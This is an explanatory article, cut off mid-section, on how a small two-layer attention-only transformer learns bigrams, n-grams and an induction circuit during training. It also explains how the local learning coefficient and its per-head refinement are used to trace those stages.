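# How Simple Patterns Are Displaced During Transformer Training, and How Previous-Token and Current-Token Heads Change Roles

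## Attention heads, n-grams and the induction circuit

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) so that it predicts text better, and the improvements come in a rough order. Small transformers first learn short, common patterns, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Later, several parts of the network begin to work together as a circuit, which can handle sequences that no stored list of phrases would cover. The network does not grow during training, so the circuit has to form from weights that were already in use. Each part of the circuit might keep its earlier function alongside the new one, or lose it. A pattern that one part loses may reappear in another part or disappear from the model's predictions altogether.

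Wang, Hoogland and colleagues looked for this kind of loss in a language model with about three million weights (*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, 2024). The model has two layers of eight attention heads each, few enough to examine one at a time.

### Tokens, loss and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the penalty for putting a low probability on the token that did come next. For a sequence of $K$ tokens it is

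$$\ell = -\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log p(t_{k+1}\mid t_1,\dots,t_k).$$

The loss on each token is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The model that Wang and colleagues studied has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly at random would give a loss of about 8.5 per token. Training lowers the average loss, but the loss doesn't specify which patterns the model should store or which part of the model should store them.

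Most work on the internals of small transformers uses the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each position in the text has a vector, called the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token at that position, a list of numbers that represents the token. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output back in. At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities.

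Layers only add to the stream, so information stays there until a later component cancels it. The vector has many dimensions (256 in Wang and colleagues' model), and a head typically writes to only a small subspace. Two heads can therefore write to the stream without interfering with each other, or a later head can read what an earlier one wrote.

An attention head moves information from one position to another, and it does so in two separable operations. One settles where the head looks. The head forms a query from the current position and compares it with a key from each position up to and including the current one, and this yields attention weights that sum to one. The other operation settles what the head writes, given where it has looked. In symbols, the output at position $i$ is

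$$h(x)_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j,\qquad A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(x^{T}W_{QK}\,x\right),$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $W_{QK}=W_Q^TW_K$ combines the query and key weights, and $W_{OV}=W_OW_V$ combines the weights that read a value and write it out. The heads of one layer run in parallel and their outputs simply add up, which is why it makes sense to ask what a single head contributes.

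A standard transformer also has MLP layers, which process each position separately and hold about two thirds of the weights. Elhage and colleagues left these layers out because they had made little progress in understanding them, and Wang and colleagues also used attention-only models. This is a drastic simplification, but it means all computation other than the embedding and unembedding happens in attention heads.

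### Simple patterns and what each layer adds

Four terms cover the simple patterns:

- A bigram is a common pair of adjacent tokens, such as "Barack Obama".
- An n-gram is a common run of n adjacent tokens. "Chamber of Commerce" is a trigram, if each word is one token.
- A skip n-gram has a gap in it. In "keep … in mind", an earlier "keep" and a current "in" make "mind" likely, whatever stood between them.
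- A multigram is any common sequence of tokens, with or without gaps, so the word covers everything above. It also covers matched brackets, such as a closing parenthesis that completes an earlier opening one.

Which of these patterns a model can predict depends on how many attention layers it has. A model with none cannot move information between positions, and it reduces to the product of the unembedding and the embedding, $W_UW_E$. It can at best approximate bigram statistics, which describe how often each token follows the current one. Deeper models keep this direct path from embedding to unembedding, which tends to fill in whatever bigram statistics the other components leave out.

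An attention layer adds one term per head to the logits. A head can attend from the current token "in" back to "keep" and raise the logit of "mind". Elhage and colleagues therefore describe a one-layer model as a bigram model plus a collection of skip-trigram tables, whose individual entries they could read directly from the weights.

The tables have a peculiar flaw. Where the head looks depends on the earlier token and the current one, while what it writes depends on the earlier token and the predicted one. No part of the head handles all three tokens jointly. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found such errors often. (The tables are also an approximation in another respect. Attention weights sum to one, so a strong match with one earlier token takes attention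 away from the others, and a head can in this way make one token's effect depend on whether another is present.)

One-layer models can copy crudely from the context. In the one that Elhage and colleagues examined, about 10 of the 12 heads were largely copying heads, which raise the probability of a token that appeared earlier, at places where general statistics make that token plausible. Such a model has no record of how the earlier token was used.

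With a second layer, heads can compose, which means a later head reads what an earlier head wrote. Without composition, a two-layer model would be a one-layer model with more heads. Elhage and colleagues distinguish Q-, K- and V-composition, in which the later head's query, key or value, respectively, uses the earlier head's output. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves from there. V-composition mattered little in the small models.

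### The induction circuit

The best-understood product of composition is the induction circuit, which predicts B after a sequence of the form A B … A. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two behaviours on repeated random tokens: it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and it raises that token's logit. The circuit needs two heads that act in a particular order.

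The induction circuit starts at the first B, where a previous-token head in the first layer attends to A, one position back, and writes a representation of A into the residual stream at B's position. The residual stream there then holds the embedding of B and, in a different subspace, a record that A came just before.

At the second A, the induction head in the second layer forms a query from that token. It computes its keys from the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to, so at each earlier position it compares the query with the preceding token rather than the token at that position. The query matches at B because B follows the first A. The head then attends to B, reads B's identity through its value weights and raises the logit of B. B's identity has almost no effect on where the head attends.

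The induction rule works for any tokens A and B, including random pairs that never occurred together in training. N-grams have to be stored individually, and each new one takes up more of the weights. If A has not appeared earlier in the text, the induction head that Elhage and colleagues studied attends to the first token and does nothing. The rule can also make some predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues followed individual tokens in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* and found that, as induction heads formed, models got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always preceded "Dursley" until then.

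How sure is it that the shifted key is what the second layer is needed for? Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture. They gave each head a trainable mix of the key at a position and the key at the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. This hands every head, for free, what a previous-token head would otherwise supply. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads and showed little of it, while deeper ones jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training. With the mixed keys, one-layer models acquired it as well, and deeper models acquired it sooner.

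Theoretical results support this. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to solve the task, while two layers with one head each are enough. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a single-layer transformer cannot do the task if its size grows more slowly than the sequence length. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) showed that two layers also suffice for induction heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens instead of one; earlier constructions used three layers.

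*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves a limit for a harder task, in which the model looks up what followed the last occurrence of the current token, then repeats the lookup from each token it finds. One attention-only layer with $k$ heads cannot perform $k+1$ of these lookups, or hops. The proof encodes the parity of $k+1$ bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even) as a hopping task, and $k$ heads in one layer cannot compute that parity.

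These theorems concern solving the task in general, so a one-layer model can still imitate induction in special cases. Elhage and colleagues found one such case. A tokenizer may keep "Ralph" whole after a space but split it into "R" and "alph" elsewhere, and some one-layer heads attend from "R" back to the whole name and predict "alph".

The induction circuit can also be built without a previous-token head. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism, in which the early head finds earlier occurrences of the current token and passes on their positions, and the later head attends one position after them. This mechanism requires positional information in the residual stream, which the attention-only models in their study do not put there. Wang and colleagues used the same attention-only architecture.

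### One attention pattern, two jobs

The term "previous-token head" describes only where a head attends. Such heads can form part of the induction circuit, but attending one token back is also useful for the much simpler task of predicting the next token from an n-gram.

Take "Chamber of Commerce" again. At "of", a previous-token head looks at "Chamber". If its output raises the logit of "Commerce" directly, the model has the beginnings of a trigram, with no second layer involved. Write $a$ for the previous token, $b$ for the current one and $c$ for a candidate next token. In the idealised case where the head always puts all its attention on the previous token, the logit of $c$ is a sum,

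$$B(b,c)+H(a,c),$$

where $B$ comes from the direct path and $H$ from the head. This is a rough sort of trigram, because "Chamber" raises "Commerce" by the same amount whether the word in between is "of" or "and". Still, it should beat a bigram.

There is some evidence that models use previous-token attention to affect the prediction directly. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models tend to have a few heads that attend mainly by position, including one that attended to either the current or the previous token. A one-layer model has no later heads to read that head's output, so any use it has must come from its direct effect on the prediction.

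Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, 2024) saw previous-token attention rise in some first-layer heads of the two-layer model while it was learning common n-grams, before the induction circuit had formed. They write only that n-gram learning "may also involve previous-token heads", and that caution seems right because they saw only that the two changes happened at the same time. Wang and colleagues, who studied the same training run, add that the two heads that become previous-token heads appear to start as simple n-gram heads.

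One head could serve both trigrams and induction, but the two require different outputs. For the trigram "Chamber of Commerce", the head should turn "Chamber" into an output that raises the logit of "Commerce". For induction, it should pass on the identity of "Chamber", and of every other token in the vocabulary, in a form that a later head can match. Both outputs have to come from a single $W_{OV}$ of limited rank, so they may compete for capacity. The size of any resulting loss would have to be measured.

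The example also shows that "the head changed its job" can mean several things. The head may attend to a different position, which is a change in $W_{QK}$. It may attend to the same position but write something different, which is a change in $W_{OV}$. In the example, it stops promoting "Commerce" and instead records "Chamber". Or a different component may start to read the head's output, which can happen without any change to the head's own weights. If the keys of a second-layer head start to read from the subspace that a previous-token head already writes to, the previous-token head becomes part of an induction circuit even though its attention pattern and output stay the same.

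Changes of this last sort can come early. Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to share a subspace while the model was still learning n-grams, before its attention patterns or predictions showed any measurable sign of induction.

The usual labels blur these distinctions. Wang and colleagues call a head a previous-token or current-token head if it attends strongly and systematically to that position, so these labels describe where the head attends. They call all other heads except induction heads multigram heads, named for what the model loses without them. A head could change labels with little change in what it writes, or keep its label while its function changes completely. The label "current-token head" is especially uninformative. A head that attends only to its own position moves no information between positions, and it might be adding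 to a prediction or preparing something for a later head. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some heads of this kind delete information from the residual stream.

### Ablation, path patching and K-composition

Ablation is the most direct way to find out what a head does. The researcher replaces the head's output, runs the model again and records how much the loss rises, and on which tokens. The replacement can be zero, the head's average output over a dataset, or its output on other, randomly chosen text. Wang and colleagues tried all three on every head. Random text separated the types of head most clearly, but only by a small margin, and the team used averages for most of their work.

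In small attention-only models, ablation gives the strongest evidence about induction heads. Olsson and colleagues found that removing these heads seemed to eliminate almost all in-context learning. But ablating one head measures only what the model loses while the other heads remain. If two heads do much the same thing, removing either one may have little effect, and both will look unimportant. Ablation also removes a head's direct effect on the prediction together with its indirect effect through later heads.

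Path patching separates those routes. To measure how much a group of first-layer heads matters to head 1:5 (layer 1, head 5, both counted from zero), Wang and colleagues first run the model with the group ablated and save the output of 1:5. They then run the intact model, replacing only the output of 1:5 with the saved one. Every other component still receives the normal signals, so any rise in loss must come from losing what the group supplies to 1:5.

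The K-composition score needs no text at all, because it compares weights. For an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$ it is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the directions that $h_1$ writes to are the ones that $h_2$'s keys respond to. Random matrices also score above zero, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the amount to expect by chance.

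A high score means that a channel exists between two heads, but ablation or path patching is needed to test whether anything important passes through it. The score is also easy to get wrong. Elhage and colleagues first reported that a single first-layer head composed with the induction heads in their two-layer model, but later found that a bug in their code had caused part of this result. After the correction, the previous-token head was as important as before, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

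## The order in which a two-layer transformer learns

Researchers can follow a head throughout training by repeating all of these measurements on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. When Wang and colleagues did this, they already had a description of the run's stages. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of a 2024 paper, divides the run into five stages, LM1 to LM5 (LM for language model), and describes what the model learns in each.

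### The model and the training run

The model reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. It has 3,355,016 weights, but only about a sixth of them are in its sixteen heads. About three quarters are in the embedding and unembedding, which each have 256 weights for each of the 5,000 tokens. A single head has roughly 33,000 weights, which limits how much it can store.

The model learns a vector for each of the 1,024 positions and, unusually, adds it to the inputs of the queries and keys but not to the residual stream. A head can therefore use position to decide where to attend, but cannot copy position information forward for a later head.

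The vocabulary is a version of GPT-2's, cut from about 50,000 tokens to 5,000, so many ordinary words are split into several tokens. "Linux" becomes "L", "in", "ux", and "Python" becomes "P", "y", "th", "on". Many of the n-grams this model has to learn are therefore spellings of single words, whereas with a larger vocabulary they would mostly be phrases.

Training ran for 50,000 steps of 100 sequences each, about five billion tokens, from a filtered subset of the Pile (a large public collection of text for training language models). The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, stayed constant, so changes in it cannot have caused any of the stage boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and used every tenth one for most of their analysis.

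### The local learning coefficient

A falling loss shows that a model is improving, but not that it has changed how it predicts. Hoogland and colleagues therefore also tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC). *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025) proposed the LLC as a measure of a neural network's complexity. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions.

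Suppose the weights sit at a local minimum $w^*$ of the loss. Take all the nearby weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher than the loss at $w^*$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume they fill. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, so does the volume, and (apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases) it follows

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. Two models with a single weight show how it behaves:

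- If the loss is $w^2$, it stays below $\epsilon$ as long as $|w|\le\epsilon^{1/2}$. The "volume" is an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=1/2$.
- If the loss is $w^4$, it stays below $\epsilon$ as long as $|w|\le\epsilon^{1/4}$. The interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda=1/4$.

Making the threshold a hundred times stricter shrinks the first interval tenfold but the second only about threefold. The LLC is lower in the second case because the loss constrains the weight less tightly.

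When the loss is a sum of such terms in different weights, their contributions to the LLC add up. For example, the loss $w_1^2+w_2^4+w_3^4$ has an LLC of $1/2+1/4+1/4=1$. A weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing. With $d$ weights the LLC is at most $d/2$, so it is rather like a count of the weights in use, except that a weight can be partly in use. The LLC doesn't depend on how steep the valley is, since $100w^2$ and $w^2$ both give 1/2.

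The volume is related to complexity because a model that stores more has to set more of its weights precisely. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so each halving takes $\lambda$ more bits to specify weights that are good enough.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can compute this volume directly for three million weights. The estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced instead disturbs the weights at random, while favouring low loss, and measures how much the loss rises on average:

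$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_n(w)\big]-\ell_n(w^*)\Big],$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}$ is over weights $w$ drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big\{-n\beta\,\ell_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big\}.$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the average loss on $n$ training sequences. The inverse temperature $\beta$ appears only in the product $n\beta$, which sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The localisation strength $\gamma$ keeps the samples close to $w^*$. If the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss much, the sampler finds those changes, the average loss over the samples hardly rises, and the estimate is low.

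The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each chain starts at $w^*$, and each step moves the weights slightly down the gradient of the loss on a small batch, slightly back towards $w^*$, and slightly in a random direction. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. This took about 200 GPU hours, compared with six to train the model.

The one-weight case shows what the tether does to the result. For the loss $aw^2$ the average can be worked out exactly, and the estimator returns

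$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\cdot\frac{2n\beta a}{2n\beta a+\gamma}.$$

With a weak tether, a direction contributes close to the correct 1/2 for any $a$. With a strong tether, shallow directions contribute too little. Wang and colleagues used $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$, which makes a direction with $a=3.3$ contribute 1/4 instead of 1/2. The estimates therefore depend partly on steepness, which does not affect the LLC itself, and their absolute size means little. Hoogland and colleagues rely instead on the rises and falls of the curve.

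### From the LLC curve to five stages

Their way of dividing up the curve comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights, but spreads its belief over all of them. After $n$ examples, most of that belief sits in the neighbourhood with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

$$F_n\approx n\,\ell_n(w^*)+\lambda(w^*)\log n.$$

The first term is lower for more accurate solutions, and the second is lower for simpler ones. Because $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, accuracy matters more as $n$ increases. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but an LLC 10 higher. Below about 9,100 examples, the simpler solution has the lower free energy, and beyond that the more accurate one does. A Bayesian learner would stay at the simpler solution for a while and then move rather suddenly to the more accurate one.

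Gradient descent is only analogous to Bayesian updating, although in small autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input) both kinds of learning make abrupt switches that show up in the estimated LLC. By this analogy, a plateau in the LLC curve would mean that the model has settled on one kind of solution. Hoogland and colleagues smooth the curve, compute its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and place a stage boundary wherever the slope is zero or close enough to it.

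| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of position, common n-grams |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None |

About four fifths of the total fall in loss comes in the first two stages, before the induction circuit exists.

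### Bigrams, then n-grams

The evidence for LM1 is a bigram score. Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each token follows each other token in the training data, which gives a distribution $\tilde q(c\mid b)$ for the token $c$ after the token $b$. They then compared it with the model's prediction $p(c)$ at a position where the current token is $b$:

$$-\sum_{c}\tilde q(c\mid b)\,\log p(c).$$

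The score is an average over 5,000 fixed positions. It reaches its lowest possible value when the model predicts exactly the bigram frequencies and ignores the rest of the text. The model came closest to that value around step 900, when it was within 0.3 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). In a passage from Plato, the model's predictions improved most during LM1 on tokens that were second halves of words, as in "te/ll" and "ab/out".

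After step 900 the score gets worse again. A model that uses more of the context should depart from bigram frequencies wherever that context supports a different prediction, and each departure makes the score worse. The decline is therefore not evidence that the model has lost its bigrams.

In LM2 the model starts to use position. When Hoogland and colleagues set the position vectors to zero, the loss at the first and thousandth tokens hardly changed at any checkpoint before step 900. From then on, zeroing the vectors raised the loss. The vectors also became more orderly, and by step 6,400 a single direction accounted for 94.2% of the variation among them, compared with about 61% expected from a random walk. They lay roughly along a line, possibly a curved one. This arrangement makes it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens, which it must do to learn n-grams on its own.

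For the n-grams themselves, Hoogland and colleagues needed a list of common ones, and took it from the full GPT-2 vocabulary. That vocabulary grew by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs of tokens, so an entry which the smaller vocabulary splits into $n$ tokens is probably a common n-gram. For each $n$ they kept the first 1,000. The n-gram score is

$$\frac{\text{average loss at position } n \text{ of ordinary text}}{\text{average loss on the last token of the common n-grams}}.$$

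The ratio rises only if the model improves more on the listed n-grams than on text in general, since getting better at using context would lower both numbers. During LM2, the ratio rose strongly for $n=3$ and $n=4$.

GPT-2's vocabulary consists mostly of words and pieces of words, so this is good evidence that the model learned to complete "h/on/or/able" and weaker evidence that it learned phrases such as "Chamber of Commerce". The score also leaves out patterns with gaps, called skip n-grams. Wang and colleagues nonetheless describe LM2 as the stage in which the model learns both n-grams and skip n-grams.

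### The induction circuit forms in two steps

For LM3 and LM4 the evidence includes what the heads attend to. The previous-token matching score comes from 10,000 sequences of random tokens, and is the average attention that a head pays from the last token to the one before it. Since the tokens are random, a head can score highly only if it looks one position back whatever it finds there. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 did so increasingly during LM3, and their scores went on rising through LM4. The previous-token heads were therefore still developing when the next stage began. (One figure in the paper counts layers and heads from one, so these two appear there as heads 2 and 5 of layer 1.)

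A similar test identifies the induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues placed a pair A B in the first half of a random sequence and a second A in the second half, then measured how strongly each head attended from the second A to the earlier occurrence. (They describe the attention as going to the first A itself, though an induction head should attend to the B after it.) This prefix-matching score rose during LM4 for heads 1:6 and 1:7. In the later stages, these two heads' K-composition scores with other first-layer heads dropped, so the induction heads came to depend on a narrower set of inputs.

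During LM4, the gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token widened. Olsson and colleagues use this gap to measure in-context learning. The model also got better at completing "D/urs/ley" in the opening of *Harry Potter* once the name had already appeared, as expected of an induction circuit. The wider gap alone would be weaker evidence of such a circuit, because anything that makes a long context more useful widens it.

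The LLC fell slightly in LM3 while the loss was still improving. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may have caused this, but they did not establish it.

They found no significant change in LM5, which covers two thirds of the training run. But the loss fell by 0.34 in that time, almost as much as in LM4, so the model was evidently still learning something that these scores do not measure.

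### How far to trust the LLC curve

The LLC has an exact meaning only at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training is almost never at one. The sampler may then find weights with lower loss than the starting point. In extreme cases the estimate turns negative. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this means the starting point was not a minimum.

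Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the error for the simplest such case, a loss that slopes evenly in one direction with gradient $g$ and has no curvature at all. In the notation used above, the estimator returns

$$-\frac{(n\beta)^2}{\gamma}\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

With $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$, a gradient of length 0.6 would lower the estimate by 1.6, about as much as the LLC fell in LM3. This is only a rough idea of the possible error, because the real loss also curves, but small dips in the curve are clearly not reliable without other evidence. A stronger tether reduces the problem, but it also makes the estimate count shallow directions even less. Hoogland and colleagues report that their estimates were stable throughout training once the tether was strong enough, and leave open why. Wang and colleagues concede that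 their checkpoints were unlikely to be minima, and they trust only the ordering of their estimates. If one head has a higher estimate than another, it probably has the higher LLC.

The sampler can go wrong even at a true minimum. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. These networks only multiply matrices together, and their exact LLC is known. Every sampler could get the right answer on average at some step size, although no theorem guarantees this. But at the step sizes where plain SGLD's average error was near zero, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adapts the step for each weight, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better at ranking networks by LLC.

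In the same comparison on single heads of a four-layer attention-only transformer, the adaptive variant gave consistent curves over training and plain SGLD did not, though there was no known answer to check them against. With a badly chosen step size, plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values with no warning sign. The work that identified the five stages also used plain SGLD.

Settings also need fresh calibration for each model. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports a calibrated estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 for a small network, while settings carried over from one network to another gave 157 ± 57. Hoogland and colleagues warn that settings that work at the end of training may also fail at earlier checkpoints in the same run.

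The Hessian trace gives the curve some independent support. It adds up the curvature of the loss at a single point, whereas the LLC estimate uses the loss at many nearby points, so the two are unlikely to have the same errors. Wang and colleagues found that the trace shows much the same developments in this language model, with more noise. But in a transformer that Hoogland and colleagues trained on linear regression, Hessian measures did not detect three of the four stage boundaries.

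The boundaries between stages of the curve also depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, whether the slope is taken with respect to $\log t$ or $t$, and how small a slope must be to count as flat. Hoogland and colleagues fixed these choices and then trained the model from five random seeds, which varied the starting weights and the order of the data. LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five runs. In three runs the method split LM5 further, but they do not interpret this split because the estimates are noisy late in training.

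Wang and colleagues trained three more seeds in the same way, and in some runs they found no LM3, the period in which the LLC of the whole model falls. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result of five out of five. Noise may partly explain the difference, since the fall is small and Wang and colleagues used four sampling chains per estimate, compared with 20 in the original analysis. The seeds may also simply differ. Every run still produced at least one previous-token head and one induction head, so a model can evidently form the circuit without a visible fall in its overall LLC.

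Larger models may not have such stages. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) estimated LLCs for models of up to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints. The LLC rose smoothly over training in all but the smallest models (14 to 70 million weights), so there were few pauses that could mark a boundary between stages.

The order of learning in the small model is better supported than the stage boundaries, because the bigram, n-gram and attention scores do not use the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model for comparison, and its predictions developed like the two-layer model's at first. It too came closest to bigram prediction at step 900, when it also began to use position and to improve on common n-grams. In its LLC curve, however, step 900 was the second boundary rather than the first, and it followed a drop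 from step 400 that the two-layer model's curve does not have. The two models' behaviour starts to diverge around LM3, when the two-layer model begins to build circuits that need the second layer.

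## Measuring simple patterns in a head against a one-layer model

The LLC of the whole model can't show whether a particular head has lost simple patterns. A fall could come from any of the sixteen heads or from the embedding, and the loss on ordinary text depends on every kind of pattern. Wang and colleagues therefore let only one head's weights vary and measure the loss on data they choose. They call the resulting measure a refined LLC.

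One way to pick out simple patterns is to replace the text's actual next tokens with the predictions of a one-layer transformer, which can learn bigrams, n-grams and skip n-grams but not the general induction rule. If a head's weights matter for matching the one-layer model's predictions, the head presumably holds simple patterns.

### The LLC of one head

Write $v$ for the weights of the head and $u$ for all the other weights, so that the model at some checkpoint is $(u^*,v^*)$. Let $\ell'$ be the loss on the chosen data. The refined LLC keeps $u^*$ fixed and asks how much room $v$ has:

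$$\mathrm{vol}(t)=\text{volume of the }v\text{ near }v^*\text{ with }\ \ell'(u^*,v)-\ell'(u^*,v^*)<t,$$

$$\lambda=-\lim_{t\to 0}\log_2\frac{\mathrm{vol}(t/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(t)}.$$

This is the same exponent as for the whole model, expressed as the number of extra bits needed each time the permitted rise in loss is halved. Wang and colleagues call the result weight-refined if $\ell'$ is the loss on ordinary training text, and data-refined if all the weights vary and only the data change. The one-layer comparison uses both refinements together.

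The estimator is almost the same. The sampler still takes noisy steps around the checkpoint, but it moves only the head's weights and computes both the gradient and the average loss on the chosen data. Wang and colleagues used a step size of 0.001, $n\beta=30$ and a localisation strength of 200, with four chains of 200 draws each and no burn-in (discarded initial draws). With these settings, in a direction that doesn't affect the loss, a weight typically moves about $1/\sqrt{200}\approx0.07$ from its checkpoint value, and after about ten steps its position depends little on where the chain started. Using four short chains is therefore less of a limitation than it may seem, at least for exploring the immediate neighbourhood.

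Holding the other weights fixed has consequences that are easy to miss. Suppose that $w_1$ belongs to one head and $w_2$ to another:

- If the loss is $(w_1+w_2)^2$, each weight has a refined LLC of 1/2, but the LLC of the pair is also only 1/2. Either weight can make up for a change in the other, and the refined LLCs count their shared job twice.
- If the loss is $w_1^2w_2^2$ and $w_1=0$, the refined LLC of $w_1$ is 1/2 when $w_2=1$ and 0 when $w_2=0$. Changing $w_2$ changes the result for $w_1$, though $w_1$ itself stays where it was.

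So the heads' refined LLCs don't sum to the model's LLC, and a first-layer head's refined LLC can change because a second-layer head has started or stopped using its output.

On ordinary text, the refined LLC seems to track something about what a head stores. The sixteen curves look alike early in training and then separate, and heads of the same type end up with curves of similar shape. In the second layer, the induction heads end with low values, as one might expect of heads that follow a short rule. Among the multigram heads, those with higher final values tend to hold more patterns. Wang and colleagues estimated the number of patterns in each head by ablating it, taking the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most in 100,000 samples of text, and counting the distinct multigrams among them.

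This is helpful evidence, but it compares different heads at the end of training. Studying displacement requires comparing a head with itself earlier in training. The correlation also doesn't establish that when a head's refined LLC falls by some amount, the head has lost a corresponding number of patterns.

The grouping of the curves also depends partly on judgment, since Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye. The usual scores for judging a clustering didn't work well with only eight curves per layer. The four clustering algorithms they ran mostly agreed with one another and with the types of head. Clusters fitted to this run mostly carried over to three other training runs, with exceptions such as a previous-token head that was grouped with the current-token heads.

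### A test on computer code

Wang and colleagues tried data refinement on code from GitHub, which shows how the method behaves on real text before we rely on an artificial loss. Code repeats variable names and bits of syntax, so induction should matter more there, while many of the n-grams of English prose should matter less. As predicted, the refined LLCs on code were higher for the induction heads and lower for the second-layer multigram heads.

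The test also separated induction heads 1:6 and 1:7. At the end of training, their refined LLCs were nearly identical on ordinary text, but on code the value for 1:6 was much higher. When Wang and colleagues ablated each head in turn, the tokens whose predictions worsened most without 1:6 did tend to involve punctuation and special characters.

On code, the curve for head 1:6 peaks several thousand steps after the curve for head 1:7. To test this difference in timing, they ablated one induction head and tracked how in-context learning developed with the other. The two heads began contributing to in-context learning at different times, in the order expected from the refined LLCs.

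For the whole model, changing the data usually made less difference. The LLC curves for Wikipedia, children's stories, scientific abstracts and several human languages mostly had the same shape as the original, shifted up or down. But some stage boundaries also moved. On several datasets, the fall in LM3 ran from about step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in $n\beta$ rather than to the data. If they are right, a modest change in the sampler's settings can move a turning point by a thousand steps, which is half the length of LM3.

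### The one-layer model as a yardstick

Applied to simple patterns, the method has four steps:

1. Train a one-layer attention-only transformer in the same way as the two-layer model. Call the finished model $M$.
2. At each position in a text, treat the probabilities that $M$ gives to all 5,000 possible next tokens as the right answer.
3. Measure how far the two-layer model's probabilities are from that answer. This distance replaces the usual loss.
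4. At each checkpoint of the two-layer model, estimate every head's refined LLC on the new loss, and compare it with the same head's refined LLC on ordinary text.

The distance in the third step is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For probabilities $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens it is

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)},$$

which is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. The new loss averages it over the positions of $n$ texts:

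$$\ell_n(w;M)=\frac{1}{n(K-1)}\sum_{i,k}D_{KL}\big(P^{M}_{i,k}\,\|\,P^{w}_{i,k}\big),$$

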